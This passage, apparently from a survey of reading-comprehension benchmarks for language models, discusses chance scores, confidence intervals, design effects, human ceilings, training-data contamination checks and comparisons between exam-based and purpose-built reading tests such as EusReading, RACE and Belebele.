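|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 38.7% (8 billion) | 1.9% (70 billion) | – |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.3% (8 billion) | 2.6% (70 billion) | 62.6% (405 billion) |
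| Qwen 2 | 45.2% (7 billion) | 2.6% (72 billion) | – |
| Gemma 2 | 41.3% (9 billion) | 2.6% (27 billion) | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.9% (8 billion) | 0.6% (70 billion) | 84.5% (671 billion) |

Lothritz and Cabot note that these models did worse than random guessing, and conclude that the exams are not a suitable test for models of this size. A simpler explanation is that most of the replies were invalid. The results tables don't separate invalid replies from wrong ones, so this is an inference, but several things support it.

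A model that understands no Luxembourgish should still score at about chance. Llama 3 70B scored 1.9%, or three right answers out of 155. Guessing with a 25% chance on each question would produce a score that low less than once in a trillion attempts. To score so low with valid replies, a model would have to recognise the right answers and avoid them. The mid-sized models also scored close to zero on the true-or-false questions, where guessing would get about half right.

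The scores also depend on the type of question. Llama 3 70B got 22.6% on vocabulary and 12.7% on grammar, where the options are often single words that are easy to copy exactly. Options in reading questions tend to be longer, and any containing a comma would be hard to tell apart in a comma-separated list. The models may also have added an explanation, or answered in German or English. They could write some Luxembourgish, since many of them produced better headlines and descriptions than models with higher exam scores.

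Some smaller models also have gaps that look like technical failures, since a model that can answer some C1 questions should be able to answer some at the easier B2 level. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 39.8% on the B1 paper and 37.1% on the C1 paper, but 0.0% on the B2 paper, which has 112 questions. The version with 2 billion parameters also scored zero on the B2 paper.

Some of the small models score about as well as blind guessing would. About half of the reading and listening questions are true or false, so guessing would get 37.3% right on average if all the others have four options, and 41.5% if they have three. Llama 3 8B got 38.7% of the reading questions and 38.1% of the listening questions right, so its scores are not evidence that it understood any of the texts. Mistral 7B, Phi 3 14B and Gemma 2 9B are also within this range, though zeros on the B2 paper lower Gemma's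 average. GLM 4, with 9 billion parameters, is clearly above the range at about 50%.

The chance score assumes that a guesser picks true and false equally often. A model that always answers "true" scores the share of statements that are true, which could be well above or below half. The two Llama 3 scores in the table are therefore weak evidence of which model reads Luxembourgish better. The smaller model may have been guessing, and the larger one probably gave answers in a form that the marking could not accept.

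### What to state with a score

A reader can only interpret an accuracy figure if the report also gives the chance score, calculated from the actual number of options, and the share of items for which each letter is the correct answer. The report should also describe the order of the options, how the model's answer was determined, how many solved examples the prompt contained, and whether the model could reason before answering. It should give the share of invalid replies and explain how they were counted.

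A short report for an invented model on EusReading could read: "The model's average accuracy over four rotations of the answer options was 70.2%, and it answered 60.2% of questions correctly in all four. Chance accuracy is 25.8%, and the most common letter in the answer key is correct for 28% of questions. We gave the model one solved example, turned reasoning off, and extracted the answer letter from its reply. We counted invalid replies, which made up 1.4% of the total, as wrong."

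Rotating the options means running the test four times, which for EusReading is about 7.5 million characters of text. It takes less compute to shuffle the options once so that each letter is correct equally often, and to publish the shuffled file. Teams in the PROFE competition can't balance the letters this way because the organisers keep the answers private. They can still rotate the options and report how often their system changes its answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct ones.

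## How precise is a score, and how high can a perfect reader score?

GPT-4 Turbo's 75.85% on EusReading means that it got 267 of the 352 questions right. Another 352 questions from the same kind of exam would probably have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions its writers could have set. The standard error is the typical distance between the accuracy on such a sample and the accuracy over all possible questions:

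SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. For GPT-4 Turbo this is √(0.7585 × 0.2415/352) = 0.0228, or 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 4.5 points here, so the interval runs from about 71% to 80%.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. The Luxembourgish exams have only 25 or 26 reading questions at each CEFR level. A model that gets half of 26 questions right has a margin of 19 points either way, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 31% to 69%. With all 155 reading questions, the margin for the best models is still five or six points. The top five models in Lothritz and Cabot's study scored between 83.2% and 88.4%, a difference of eight answers.

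Sampling error may also explain why most of their models did better on the B2 paper than on the B1 paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 6.8 points, with a margin of error of nearly ten, so it could be luck. Other models also did better on the B2 paper, but they all answered the same questions, so their agreement is evidence that this B2 paper was easier for models than this B1 paper, not that B2 questions are easier in general.

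The simple formula works badly for small sets, especially when the score is close to 0% or 100%. A model with 24 right answers out of 26 gets an interval from 82% to 103%, and a model with all 26 right gets a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval,

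(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 95% Wilson interval is 76% to 98% for 24 right out of 26, and 87% to 100% for a perfect score. For GPT-4 Turbo on EusReading, the two methods differ by less than half a point.

Some of the error comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Miller recommends asking each question several times and using the average as its score. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking each one four times instead of once halves the variance of the overall score. The four runs of a rotation test have a similar benefit, but running 352 questions four times is not equivalent to asking 1,408 different questions, because the four answers to each question are not independent.

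### Questions that share a passage

Questions on the same passage aren't independent either. A model that misunderstands who is speaking in a story is likely to get several questions about it wrong. The variance of a total score is the sum of the items' variances plus the covariances between them, and the simple formula assumes that the covariances are zero. If m questions share each passage and their results correlate at r, every item adds m − 1 covariances of r × p(1 − p). This multiplies the variance by the design effect,

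1 + (m − 1)r.

An EGA exam generally has ten reading questions. If all ten are about one passage and the correlation between answers to them (r) is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. EusReading's 352 questions then carry as much information as 185 independent ones, and GPT-4 Turbo's margin of error grows from 4.5 to 6.2 points.

A correlation of 0.1 is realistic for RACE. Miller calculated the standard error of an Anthropic model's score on the 3,498 high-school test questions, which belong to 1,045 passages. It was 0.46 points when the questions were treated as independent and 0.51 points when shared passages were taken into account. The design effect is (0.51/0.46)² = 1.23, and with an average of 3.3 questions per passage, r is about 0.1. On DROP, another reading test, with about 16 questions per passage, accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, which implies a correlation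 of roughly 0.5. At that value, EusReading would be only as precise as a test of 64 independent questions. Nobody has published the correlation for the Basque exams, whose passages are much longer than RACE's.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on real results. When a small model attempted 100 maths problems from 100 different templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, but the ordinary confidence interval stayed about as wide, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Results on variants of one template correlated at about 0.74, compared with about 0.03 for coding tasks from one software project, so a tester needs data to estimate r.

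It is hard to estimate r from a test with few passages. Qiu tried a common remedy, resampling whole templates, but it reached only 85% coverage with ten templates. Estimating r from earlier results worked better, and on the coding tasks the results of ten other systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new system. If the people who run models on EusReading published which items each model got right, others could estimate r the same way.

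### Comparing two models

The margin for a single score overstates the uncertainty when comparing two models on the same items, because both do better on easy questions and worse on hard ones. Suppose model A gets 267 of EusReading's items right and model B gets 246, a lead of 6.0 points for A. If they had taken different tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 3.3 points and the margin would be 6.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

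A paired comparison looks at each item separately. Say both models are right on 226 items, only A on 41, only B on 20 and neither on 65. Only the 61 items on which they differ matter. With b = 41 and c = 20, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(61 − 21²/352)/352 = 2.2 points.

The margin falls to 4.3 points, and chance would not easily produce a lead as large as A's. If the differences cluster by passage with a design effect of 1.9, however, the margin rises to 5.9 points and A's lead barely exceeds it. This calculation needs the results for each item, so two published averages are not enough.

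By the same method, detecting a true gap δ four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 7.85 × v/δ² independent questions, where v is the variance of the item-by-item differences. In an example, Miller calculates that a three-point gap requires 969 questions and advises using at least 1,000. The figure should be 727, because the example's assumptions give v = 1/12, not 1/9. But the example also assumes that each item's score is a probability. Right-or-wrong marks vary more, so they require more questions. For models A and B, v is 0.17, and detecting a three-point gap takes about 1,480. Even if EusReading's items are independent, it can reliably detect only gaps of about six points or more between such models.

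Leaderboards also compare many pairs of models, so some differences can appear significant by chance. The 45 models in the Luxembourgish study form 990 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about 50 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six similar models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly, but only three did after correction for the number of comparisons.

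### Items without one right answer

Sampling error shrinks as a test grows, but the effect of faulty items doesn't. If two options are equally defensible, even a perfect reader has an even chance of choosing the key. If the key is wrong, a perfect reader always gets the item wrong. For example, if the answer file for the library item wrongly listed C, that the library closes at six on weekdays, someone who understood the passage would get the item wrong, while a program that only matched words would get it right.

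The human ceiling is the highest accuracy a careful reader can reach on a test where some items lack a single right answer. Estimates for RACE depend heavily on who judged the items. The table shows the share that each group found faulty.

| Who judged | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues themselves | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Crowdworkers labelling questions for Lai and colleagues | 1.8% | 7.1% |
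| Zyrianova and colleagues (overlapping options only) | – | 8.3% |
| Three crowdworkers, unanimously, for Berzak and colleagues | 8.0% | 22.5% |

Lai and colleagues judged 94.5% of RACE questions valid overall and took this as the ceiling. Berzak and colleagues found that all three of their judges rejected 18.3% of RACE questions, but only 3.4% of OneStopQA questions. Their sample of 648 RACE questions has a sampling error of about three points, which is too small to explain the gap between their 18.3% and the 5.5% that Lai and colleagues judged invalid.

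The tasks were different, though. Lai and colleagues' crowdworkers both answered and labelled each question, and "ambiguous" was one of five labels. The judges in the later study were asked directly whether a question had one correct answer, several or none, which encourages objections. Some may also have blamed the question when they found the passage hard, although three people would have had to do so for the same item. The true share of faulty high-school items probably lies between the 8.3% in the audit and 22.5%.

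The audit doesn't measure how many answer keys are wrong. Zyrianova and colleagues counted overlaps, where more than one option satisfies the question, and found 41 items whose options disagree with the passage. They had no category for wrong keys and only cite another team's check of them.

To estimate the ceiling, Berzak and colleagues gave every valid item a value of 1. An invalid item got 1 divided by the average number of options that the judges considered correct, with "none" counting as four. On RACE, where 81.7% of items were valid, the estimated ceiling of 88.8% implies a value of about 0.39 for each invalid item (0.817 + 0.183 × 0.39 = 0.888). The method doesn't compare the judges' answers with the key, so an unambiguous item with the wrong key still counts as 1. Wrong keys would put RACE's real ceiling below 88.8%.

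| | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Students in the laboratory | 84.7% | 95.3% |
| Paid online participants | 74.8% | 80.7% |

The laboratory figures come from 12 university students who each answered 36 items, half from RACE and half from OneStopQA. With only 216 answers on RACE, the margin of error is about five points, so the students' 84.7% is compatible with the estimated ceiling. They did much better on OneStopQA, even though its texts have longer sentences and score as harder on readability formulas. This supports Berzak and colleagues' view that people lose marks on RACE mainly because of poor items.

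On OneStopQA, where nearly every item is sound, the online participants scored almost 15 points below the students, despite earning a bonus for each correct answer. Faulty items can't explain that gap, and inattention is the likelier reason. Inattention probably also explains much of the gap on RACE between the 94.5% ceiling and the 73.3% scored by Lai and colleagues' crowdworkers.

### Scores above the ceiling

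Current models score above RACE's estimated ceiling. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 96.3% on the 380 questions that Eltahir and colleagues used. If 18.3% of those questions were faulty and the model got all the others right, it must have matched the answer key on (96.3 − 81.7)/18.3 = 80% of the faulty ones. A careful reader with no other information would be expected to match it on about 39% of them.

One explanation is that many of the "faulty" items have a best answer, which a strong reader can find even if a second option is defensible. The 380 questions may also be cleaner than the sample the judges saw. For middle-school items alone, the estimated ceiling is 94.7%, which is within the margin of about two points on the model's score. But a model could also have learned which answers teachers tend to prefer, as the passage-free results suggest, or have seen the answer key during training.

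The ceiling is the expected score for a reader who relies on the text. A model can exceed it, but the extra points are not evidence of better reading. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 95.8% on the same questions, with two fewer correct answers than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a couple of doubtful answer keys could reverse their order. At this level, a strong model's errors are more useful for finding bad questions than for ranking models. If several strong models choose the same "wrong" option, a human should reread the question.

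No one has published a ceiling for EusReading, the Luxembourgish exams or the Spanish ones. Exam boards check their items, so the ceilings are probably higher than RACE's, but digitising an exam can introduce errors. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 75.85% is well below any plausible ceiling, but a score of 97% would be hard to interpret without knowing the ceiling.

### What counts as human performance

A score of 80% on RACE is higher than the crowdworkers' scores in both studies, lower than the students' scores in the laboratory and well above a 60% pass mark. Whether a model with that score has reached "human performance" depends on which comparison its developer chooses.

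Crowdworkers' scores depend on how carefully they work for small payments as well as on how well they read. Supervised students or graduates give a better idea of the highest score the items allow, but there are usually few of them, and they read far better than most of the exam's intended takers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Reading benchmarks would benefit from the same rule. Lai and colleagues report that two experienced crowdworkers answered each question, but not how many people took part or how well they knew English.

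Cambridge's pretest results allow a model to be compared with the candidates for whom the questions were written. Those candidates take the exam for their own level, so a model that scores 80% on the C2 items has scored higher than the average C2 candidate in the pretest, not the average reader of English. RACE doesn't allow a comparison with its original candidates.

An exam board decides the pass mark, but on a short exam luck also affects who passes. PROFE's 282 exams have about 22 scored answers each, and a system needs more than 60% to pass, or at least 14 out of 22. A system whose true accuracy is 70% would fail such an exam almost one time in five, even if its answers were independent. Human candidates of the same ability run the same risk, but an exam board can offer them another attempt with new questions.

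## Have the models already seen the exams?

Exam boards give candidates who resit an exam new questions, but a language model may be tested on questions that were already in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Part of its score then reflects memory rather than reading comprehension. The companies behind the strongest models don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell how large that part is.

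### How exam papers get into training data

Language models learn mostly from text on the web, where exam material is easy to find. Exam boards post model papers online so that candidates can practise. Instituto Cervantes' website has *DELE B2/C1 para escolares* (2025), a complete model exam for schoolchildren, although a notice at the front forbids copying and says that the booklet must be destroyed after the exam session. Teachers and language schools repost such papers. Platas and colleagues collected Spanish exercises from language schools' websites, a teaching blog and a university language institute, and some of the matching exercises came from official DELE exams. Because these pages are meant for practice, many presumably include the answers. The Chinese websites used to build RACE also offered exams with answer keys, although one stored its keys as images, which a text scraper would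 miss.

Exam writers also take passages from the press, so a passage can be in the training data even if the exam isn't. Latxa trained on articles from the Basque daily *Egunkaria* (2001–2006) and from 33 news websites, and EusReading's exams date from 1998 to 2008. An exam writer in 2005 could easily have chosen an article that Latxa later trained on. The risk is higher in small languages. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of speech recognition in West Frisian, points out that such languages have few texts and that the same ones keep turning up.

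### What a model gains

A model gains little on a multiple-choice item from having seen the passage in training without its questions and answers, because the test supplies the passage anyway. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023) reviews earlier studies that removed every test item overlapping with the training data and scored the models again. The scores hardly changed, even where the overlap was heavy, and some rose slightly.

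Gap-filling is an exception. The missing fragments come from the original text, so a model that remembers the text also knows the answers. During the test, some of Platas and colleagues' systems searched Google for the first line of the exercise, usually its title, and gave the model the first 4,000 characters of the pages they found. If one of those pages was the original article, the excerpt could have contained the missing fragments. With the search, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the gaps rose from 89.8% to 92.6%, or from 97 to 100 right answers out of 108, so the gain could be luck.

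A model that has trained on a question and its options without the answer key may recognize them, but it still has to work out the answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared more than 20 models on clean questions, questions whose text alone was in the training data, and questions whose text and answer were both in the training data. Most models scored highest on the last group.

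A model that saw the answer key in training can answer without reading the passage. To measure this effect, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks for *LeakScale*, each with four possible values to fill in. The right value was arbitrary, so no model could work it out. Singh trained two copies of each model, gave each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on the same tasks. Models scored about 25%, which is chance, without the answers and between 28.1% and 35.7% with them, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. If the models guessed blindly at everything else, they had memorised only 4% to 14% of the answers, even though each answer appeared in 64 training examples. The gain was almost as large when Singh reworded the tasks. Its size depends on the training settings, so we can't simply subtract it from an exam score.

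Memorised answers add more to a weak model's score than to a strong one's. If a model would get a share *a* of the items right on its own and has memorised the answers to a random share *c*, its expected accuracy is

a + c(1 − a).

If two models have each memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions (c = 0.2), one that would score 95% gets 96%, and one that would score 50% gets 60%. The better model's lead shrinks from 45 points to 36. In practice, larger models seem to memorise more. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report* found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gained 6% and 11% on the contaminated parts of two question sets, while the 7-billion version gained 5% and 6%.

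### Searching the training data for copies

The usual way to look for contamination is an n-gram overlap check. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "closes at six on weekdays" in the library passage is a 5-gram. Latxa's training data are public, and Etxaniz and colleagues checked them against each of their test sets in four steps:

1. They put the training documents into a search index, converted the text to lower case and removed very common words and all auxiliary verbs.
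2. For each test text, they looked for the longest run of words that also occurs in the training documents. They started with a run as long as the whole text and went down to a single word.
3. For a given n, they took only the texts with at least n words and calculated the share that had a match of that length.
4. They repeated this for five values of n, which were the shortest, lower-quartile, median, upper-quartile and longest lengths of the texts in the set.

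For EusReading, these lengths were 1, 5, 57, 578 and 808 words. The jump from 5 to 57 probably comes from mixing short questions with long passages. Of the texts with at least five words, 88.1% shared a five-word run with the training data. Any long Basque text is likely to contain some common five-word phrase, so this overlap is not a concern. None shared a run of 57 words, which would almost certainly have been a copy. Etxaniz and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of wholesale contamination or leaked answers.

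The result is good evidence that no complete EusReading passage was in the Basque data. It is weaker evidence about partial copies, because the published figures omit every length between 5 and 57 words. If an exam writer had shortened a newspaper article and changed a few words in each paragraph, the longest match might be 30 words, and the passage would count as clean. The 57-word test also can't detect copies of most of the questions, which are shorter than that. It covers only the Basque data, not the training data of GPT-4 Turbo or of Llama 2, the model Latxa started from. EusReading has been public with its answer keys since 2024, so newer models could have trained on the set itself.

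Changing a few words can make the check miss a copy. The library sentence has 22 words and therefore ten 13-grams, all of which contain the word "stays". If a teacher reposts the sentence with "remains", no 13-gram matches. Translation removes nearly all matches, so a comparison with the English originals would not flag Platas and colleagues' Spanish version of 2,500 RACE questions, even though a model trained on it would have seen the same stories, questions and answers.

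One remedy is to compare meanings as well as words. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models, adds a search for training examples whose sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) are close to those of the test questions. An example counts as contaminated only if it tests the same thing as the test question, so two different questions that are both about library hours would not count as a match. This finds paraphrases, but it still requires access to the training data.

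Without that access, researchers can only test the model's behaviour, for example by asking it to complete a test item from memory. The West Frisian study warns that this may fail with closed models such as GPT-4, which have safeguards against repeating training text word for word.

Even when the data are public, the result depends on which data researchers search. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched several huge collections of web text for 24 test sets. The researchers cut each test text into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in a collection. For reading tests they checked the passages, and 40.1% of SQuAD's were dirty in one collection but only 2.8% in another. They also examined the matching pages and found that, in the collection where SQuAD's share was highest, 82.6% of all dirty test items appeared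 with the question and the correct answer in their original form. RACE was not among the 24 sets.

### Tests on RACE

Three developers of large models have checked RACE against their own training data. The most recent check, in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), used eight-word matches and estimated how much contamination raised each score. The row for RACE is blank, which doesn't mean that RACE was clean, because Meta left out results that were not significant, for instance when too few items were clean or too few were contaminated.

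Google's *GLaM* (2021) reports that 2,552 of the 3,451 high-school items in RACE's development set (74%) overlapped with the training data, as did 838 of the 1,436 middle-school items (58%). A single match was enough to flag an item, and a match was a run of 8 to 13 words, according to the overview in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024). A 13-word run can start at 341 places in a high-school passage of average length. If each run had an independent 0.4% chance of appearing somewhere in the 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, 74% of passages would have at least one match. A quotation or a common phrase could be enough to flag an item. The figures are best read as an upper limit on how many items appeared in the training data in some form, and they don't show how many answer keys did.

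The 13-gram rule came from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI flagged any test item that shared a 13-gram with the training data. It deliberately flagged too many items so that it could be highly confident the rest were clean. Researchers can then compare a model's score on the clean items with its score on all items. This kind of rule can also flag items for harmless reasons. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found matches for under 0.3% of items in nine of twelve test sets, and traced the matches in the other three to passages rather than leaked answers.

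None of the three checks covers a current model. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores high without the passages, and only Google could check how much of that score comes from memorised items.

### Keeping the exams out of reach

Winkler and Díaz (2025) explain in *NIL-UCM at PROFE 2025* that PROFE's organisers withhold the answers, and held back half of the Spanish exams, to prevent overfitting and contamination. But these are real exams that candidates have already sat (each exercise in the files carries the date of its exam, such as 22 May 2010), and solved copies of some may be online.

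Several teams prepared for the 2025 competition with similar material. Platas and colleagues used the exercises they had collected, including exams published by Instituto Cervantes, to choose models and prompts but not to train. Cantero-Romero and Jiménez-Zafra, in *SINAI at PROFE 2025*, tried out prompts on books that prepare candidates for the DELE. Choosing a prompt gives a model far less help than training on the answers, but if a published exam was also in the test, any team that used it tuned its system on test questions. For 2026, IberLEF recommends, but does not require, that entrants avoid solved Instituto Cervantes exams because some of them could be in the test.

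Once Instituto Cervantes and UNED publish the exercises, withholding the answer keys will protect the set less well, because anyone can have a strong model solve the exercises and post the answers. Judging by the best system's multiple-choice score in 2025, nearly all of those answers would be correct.

*LuxIT* considers it unlikely that the INLL's unpublished exams were in the Wikipedia and news articles used to make its training data. This is plausible for the questions and answer keys, but if the INLL took a reading text from a news article, that text could still be in the data.

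Cambridge University Press & Assessment gives researchers both the questions and the answer keys, but asks them not to share the dataset with services that would train on it. This request appears on the download page but not in the numbered terms of the licence, and Cambridge has no obvious way to check whether users comply.

The most reliable way to rule out training on the test is to use an exam that candidates sat after the model's training data ended. Exam boards produce new exams every year, but each has few reading questions. EusReading's 352 items come from eleven years of exams, an average of 32 a year. A score of 75% on 32 items has a margin of error of 15 percentage points either way. The new exams may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a tester would need to compare several models on both.

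### The cost of secrecy

To test a closed model on a secret exam, researchers have to send the questions to the company that runs it. Cantero-Romero and Jiménez-Zafra sent whole exam texts and questions to Gemini through Google's API. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Lothritz and Cabot tested on the Luxembourgish exams, also runs on company servers. Whether the questions end up in training data depends on the service's terms and on whether the company follows them. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing only models they can run themselves, but that leaves out the strongest ones.

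Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Zyrianova and colleagues could audit RACE because anyone can download it. Platas and colleagues found duplicates and incomplete texts in the Spanish set because entrants receive the exercises. One beginners' question asked on which day there was a party, with Monday, Friday and Saturday as options. The timetable in the file skipped from Thursday to Saturday, so the answer was missing. DeepSeek-R1 ruled out the other two days because they listed no party, and got the point for choosing Friday. A system that depended on finding the answer in the text would have failed.

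Entrants who receive the texts without the answer key can notice a missing paragraph but not a wrong key. Outsiders have neither the questions nor the keys for the Luxembourgish exams, so they can't check whether the mid-sized models scored near zero because their replies were invalid.

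## How do exam-based sets compare with other reading tests?

Researchers who can't get an exam, or don't want to send a secret one to a company, can use reading tests unrelated to classrooms. The main difference is the question writer's goal. Exam writers want to separate strong candidates from weak ones, while people who write questions for models usually want to stop them from using a shortcut or to get a large number of questions.

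### Answers copied from the text

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. A model has to copy its answer from the passage instead of choosing from a list, so blind guessing is nearly useless. The library sentence, for example, has 22 words and therefore 22 × 23/2 = 253 stretches of consecutive words that could be the answer.

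The usual score for such answers is F1, which gives partial credit:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. Suppose the question is when the library closes on Thursdays and the correct answer is "eight". A model that answers "until eight" has P = 1/2 and R = 1, and scores 0.67. Human scores also depend on how strictly the researchers match answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues report 86.8% for people. *NewsQA* (2016), which describes a rival set, cites 90.5% from SQuAD's makers and got only 80.7% with a method of its own.

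SQuAD requires every answer to appear word for word in the passage, which limits what question writers can ask. Most of RACE's questions would not fit this format because their correct answers reword the passage.

*MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) extended the format to 306 languages by having Gemini 1.5 Pro write two to ten questions about each Wikipedia article, with answers copied from the article. A program discarded any answer that did not appear in the article. The model then reworded each question without seeing the article, to make answers harder to find by matching words. Smart stopped at 5,000 questions per language, but the articles ran out first in 101 languages. The set has 1,220,757 questions, including 383 in Gothic, which has no native speakers.

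The quality checks were thin. In 30 of the languages, 156 volunteers rated how natural a sample of questions sounded, and each of those languages averaged better than "mostly natural". But the volunteers were told to ignore whether a question could be answered, so the ratings don't measure whether the answers are right. The rewording could also have changed the meaning of some questions. The best of six models averaged an F1 of 55.8% over 261 languages. Smart takes this as a sign that the test is hard enough, but faulty questions would also lower the scores.

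### Questions written with models in mind

*The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions because scores on answers copied from the passage depend on how a language builds its words. In Basque, for example, *Bilbon* means "in Bilbao" and *Bilbora* means "to Bilbao". If the scoring compares whole words, a model that answers *Bilbo* instead of *Bilbon* scores zero, although it has found the right city.

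Belebele has 900 questions on 488 short passages, which come from a translation test built on Wikinews, a travel guide and a children's encyclopedia. Writers produced the questions in English over five rounds of feedback, and learned how models and people approach such tests differently. They avoided questions that need outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Human translators then translated everything into the other languages, so every language has the same 900 questions.

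One Belebele passage says that most insects can fold back their wings, which lets them hide in more small places. The question asks what this ability increases. The passage also mentions food, mates and flight, so a reader has to connect the folded wings with hiding places to answer correctly. A simple classifier that used only which words occurred scored 28% on Belebele, compared with 44% on MCTest, which uses children's stories. Four of Belebele's makers each answered about 30 of its English questions and averaged 97.6%.

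Translating so much material causes mistakes, and Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that their translators found faults in the passages, more often in languages with few resources. There is a mistake even in the paper's illustration, where the Khmer version of the second insect question asks what damage the former Australian government expected from ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, but the answer options are still about insects. This error may be only in the figure, but a researcher who can't read Khmer would not notice one like it in the data.

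*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 questions meant to be impossible to answer by skimming. Twenty-two freelance writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read texts averaging 5,159 tokens and wrote ten questions on each. Five other people then had 40 seconds to search the text for an answer and five more seconds to choose one, while another group worked without a time limit. Writers earned a bonus for each question that most readers got wrong with the time limit but readers got right without it. Almost exactly half of the questions met this standard.

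The method made word matching ineffective. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the text scores 26.6%, about the same as guessing. People scored 93.5%, but this is the majority vote of three readers, which cancels out individual mistakes, so a typical reader would score lower.

QuALITY's questions depend less on the whole text than its length suggests. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of models on long documents, found that most could be solved by finding the right paragraphs. QuALITY's own readers similarly judged that only about a quarter of the questions needed a third or more of the text.

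### Exams that test something else

*ReClor* (2020) takes its questions from the GMAT and the LSAT, which American business and law schools use to select applicants, rather than from language exams. *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (2025) reports that ReClor has 6,138 questions with four options each, and that every sentence of a passage matters to the answer. A typical question gives an argument and asks for its flaw or for what follows from it.

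Raina and colleagues report that graduate students score 63% on ReClor, so a fluent reader can easily get questions wrong. Their model, trained on RACE++, scored 86.8% on RACE++ and 48.8% on ReClor. A low ReClor score is therefore weak evidence of poor English. Researchers still use ReClor to test reasoning, as in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026).

DREAM comes from exams for learners of English and is closer to RACE. Raina and colleagues count 10,197 questions on 6,444 dialogues. Readers have to keep track of who said what. When Raina and colleagues gave their model more and more of each dialogue, starting from the beginning, accuracy rose slowly at first, which they took as a sign that the evidence is scattered over several turns. With the whole dialogue, the model did almost as well as on RACE++ (79% against 82% after correction for guessing).

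| Set | Who wrote the questions | Questions | Passage length | Options | Skill it stresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | crowdworkers | 107,785 | one paragraph | none | finding a fact |
| MultiWikiQA | a language model | 1,220,757 in 306 languages | a Wikipedia article | none | finding a fact, in many languages |
| Belebele | hired writers, then translators | 900 in each of 122 variants | 79 words in English | 4 | reading a short text closely |
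| QuALITY | freelance writers | 6,737 | 5,159 tokens | 4 | using evidence from a long text |
| ReClor | admission-test writers | 6,138 | one paragraph | 4 | logical reasoning |
| DREAM | language examiners | 10,197 | one dialogue | 3 | following a conversation |
| RACE | Chinese teachers | 97,687 | 322 words | 4 | school English |
| EusReading | Basque examiners | 352 | 5,340 characters | 2–4 | reading Basque at C1 |

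### The same models on two Basque tests

Basque has both an exam set, EusReading, and a version of Belebele. Etxaniz and colleagues gave both to the same models in 2024. Sainz, Perez and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) with newer models, including versions of Latxa built on Llama 3.1. All the models in the table did better on Belebele. Three of the weakest models in the 2024 study did slightly better on EusReading, but they scored between 23% and 29% on both tests, which is close to what guessing would give.

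| Model | Tested | EusReading | Belebele | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 7B | 2024 | 25.00% | 37.33% | 12.3 |
| Latxa 70B | 2024 | 50.57% | 71.67% | 21.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 36.65% | 57.33% | 20.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 75.85% | 90.67% | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | 49.72% | 73.89% | 24.2 |
| New Latxa 8B | 2025 | 61.93% | 83.00% | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2025 | 72.16% | 89.11% | 17.0 |
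| New Latxa 70B | 2025 | 78.98% | 91.00% | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 84.38% | 92.89% | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 87.39% | 94.22% | 6.8 |

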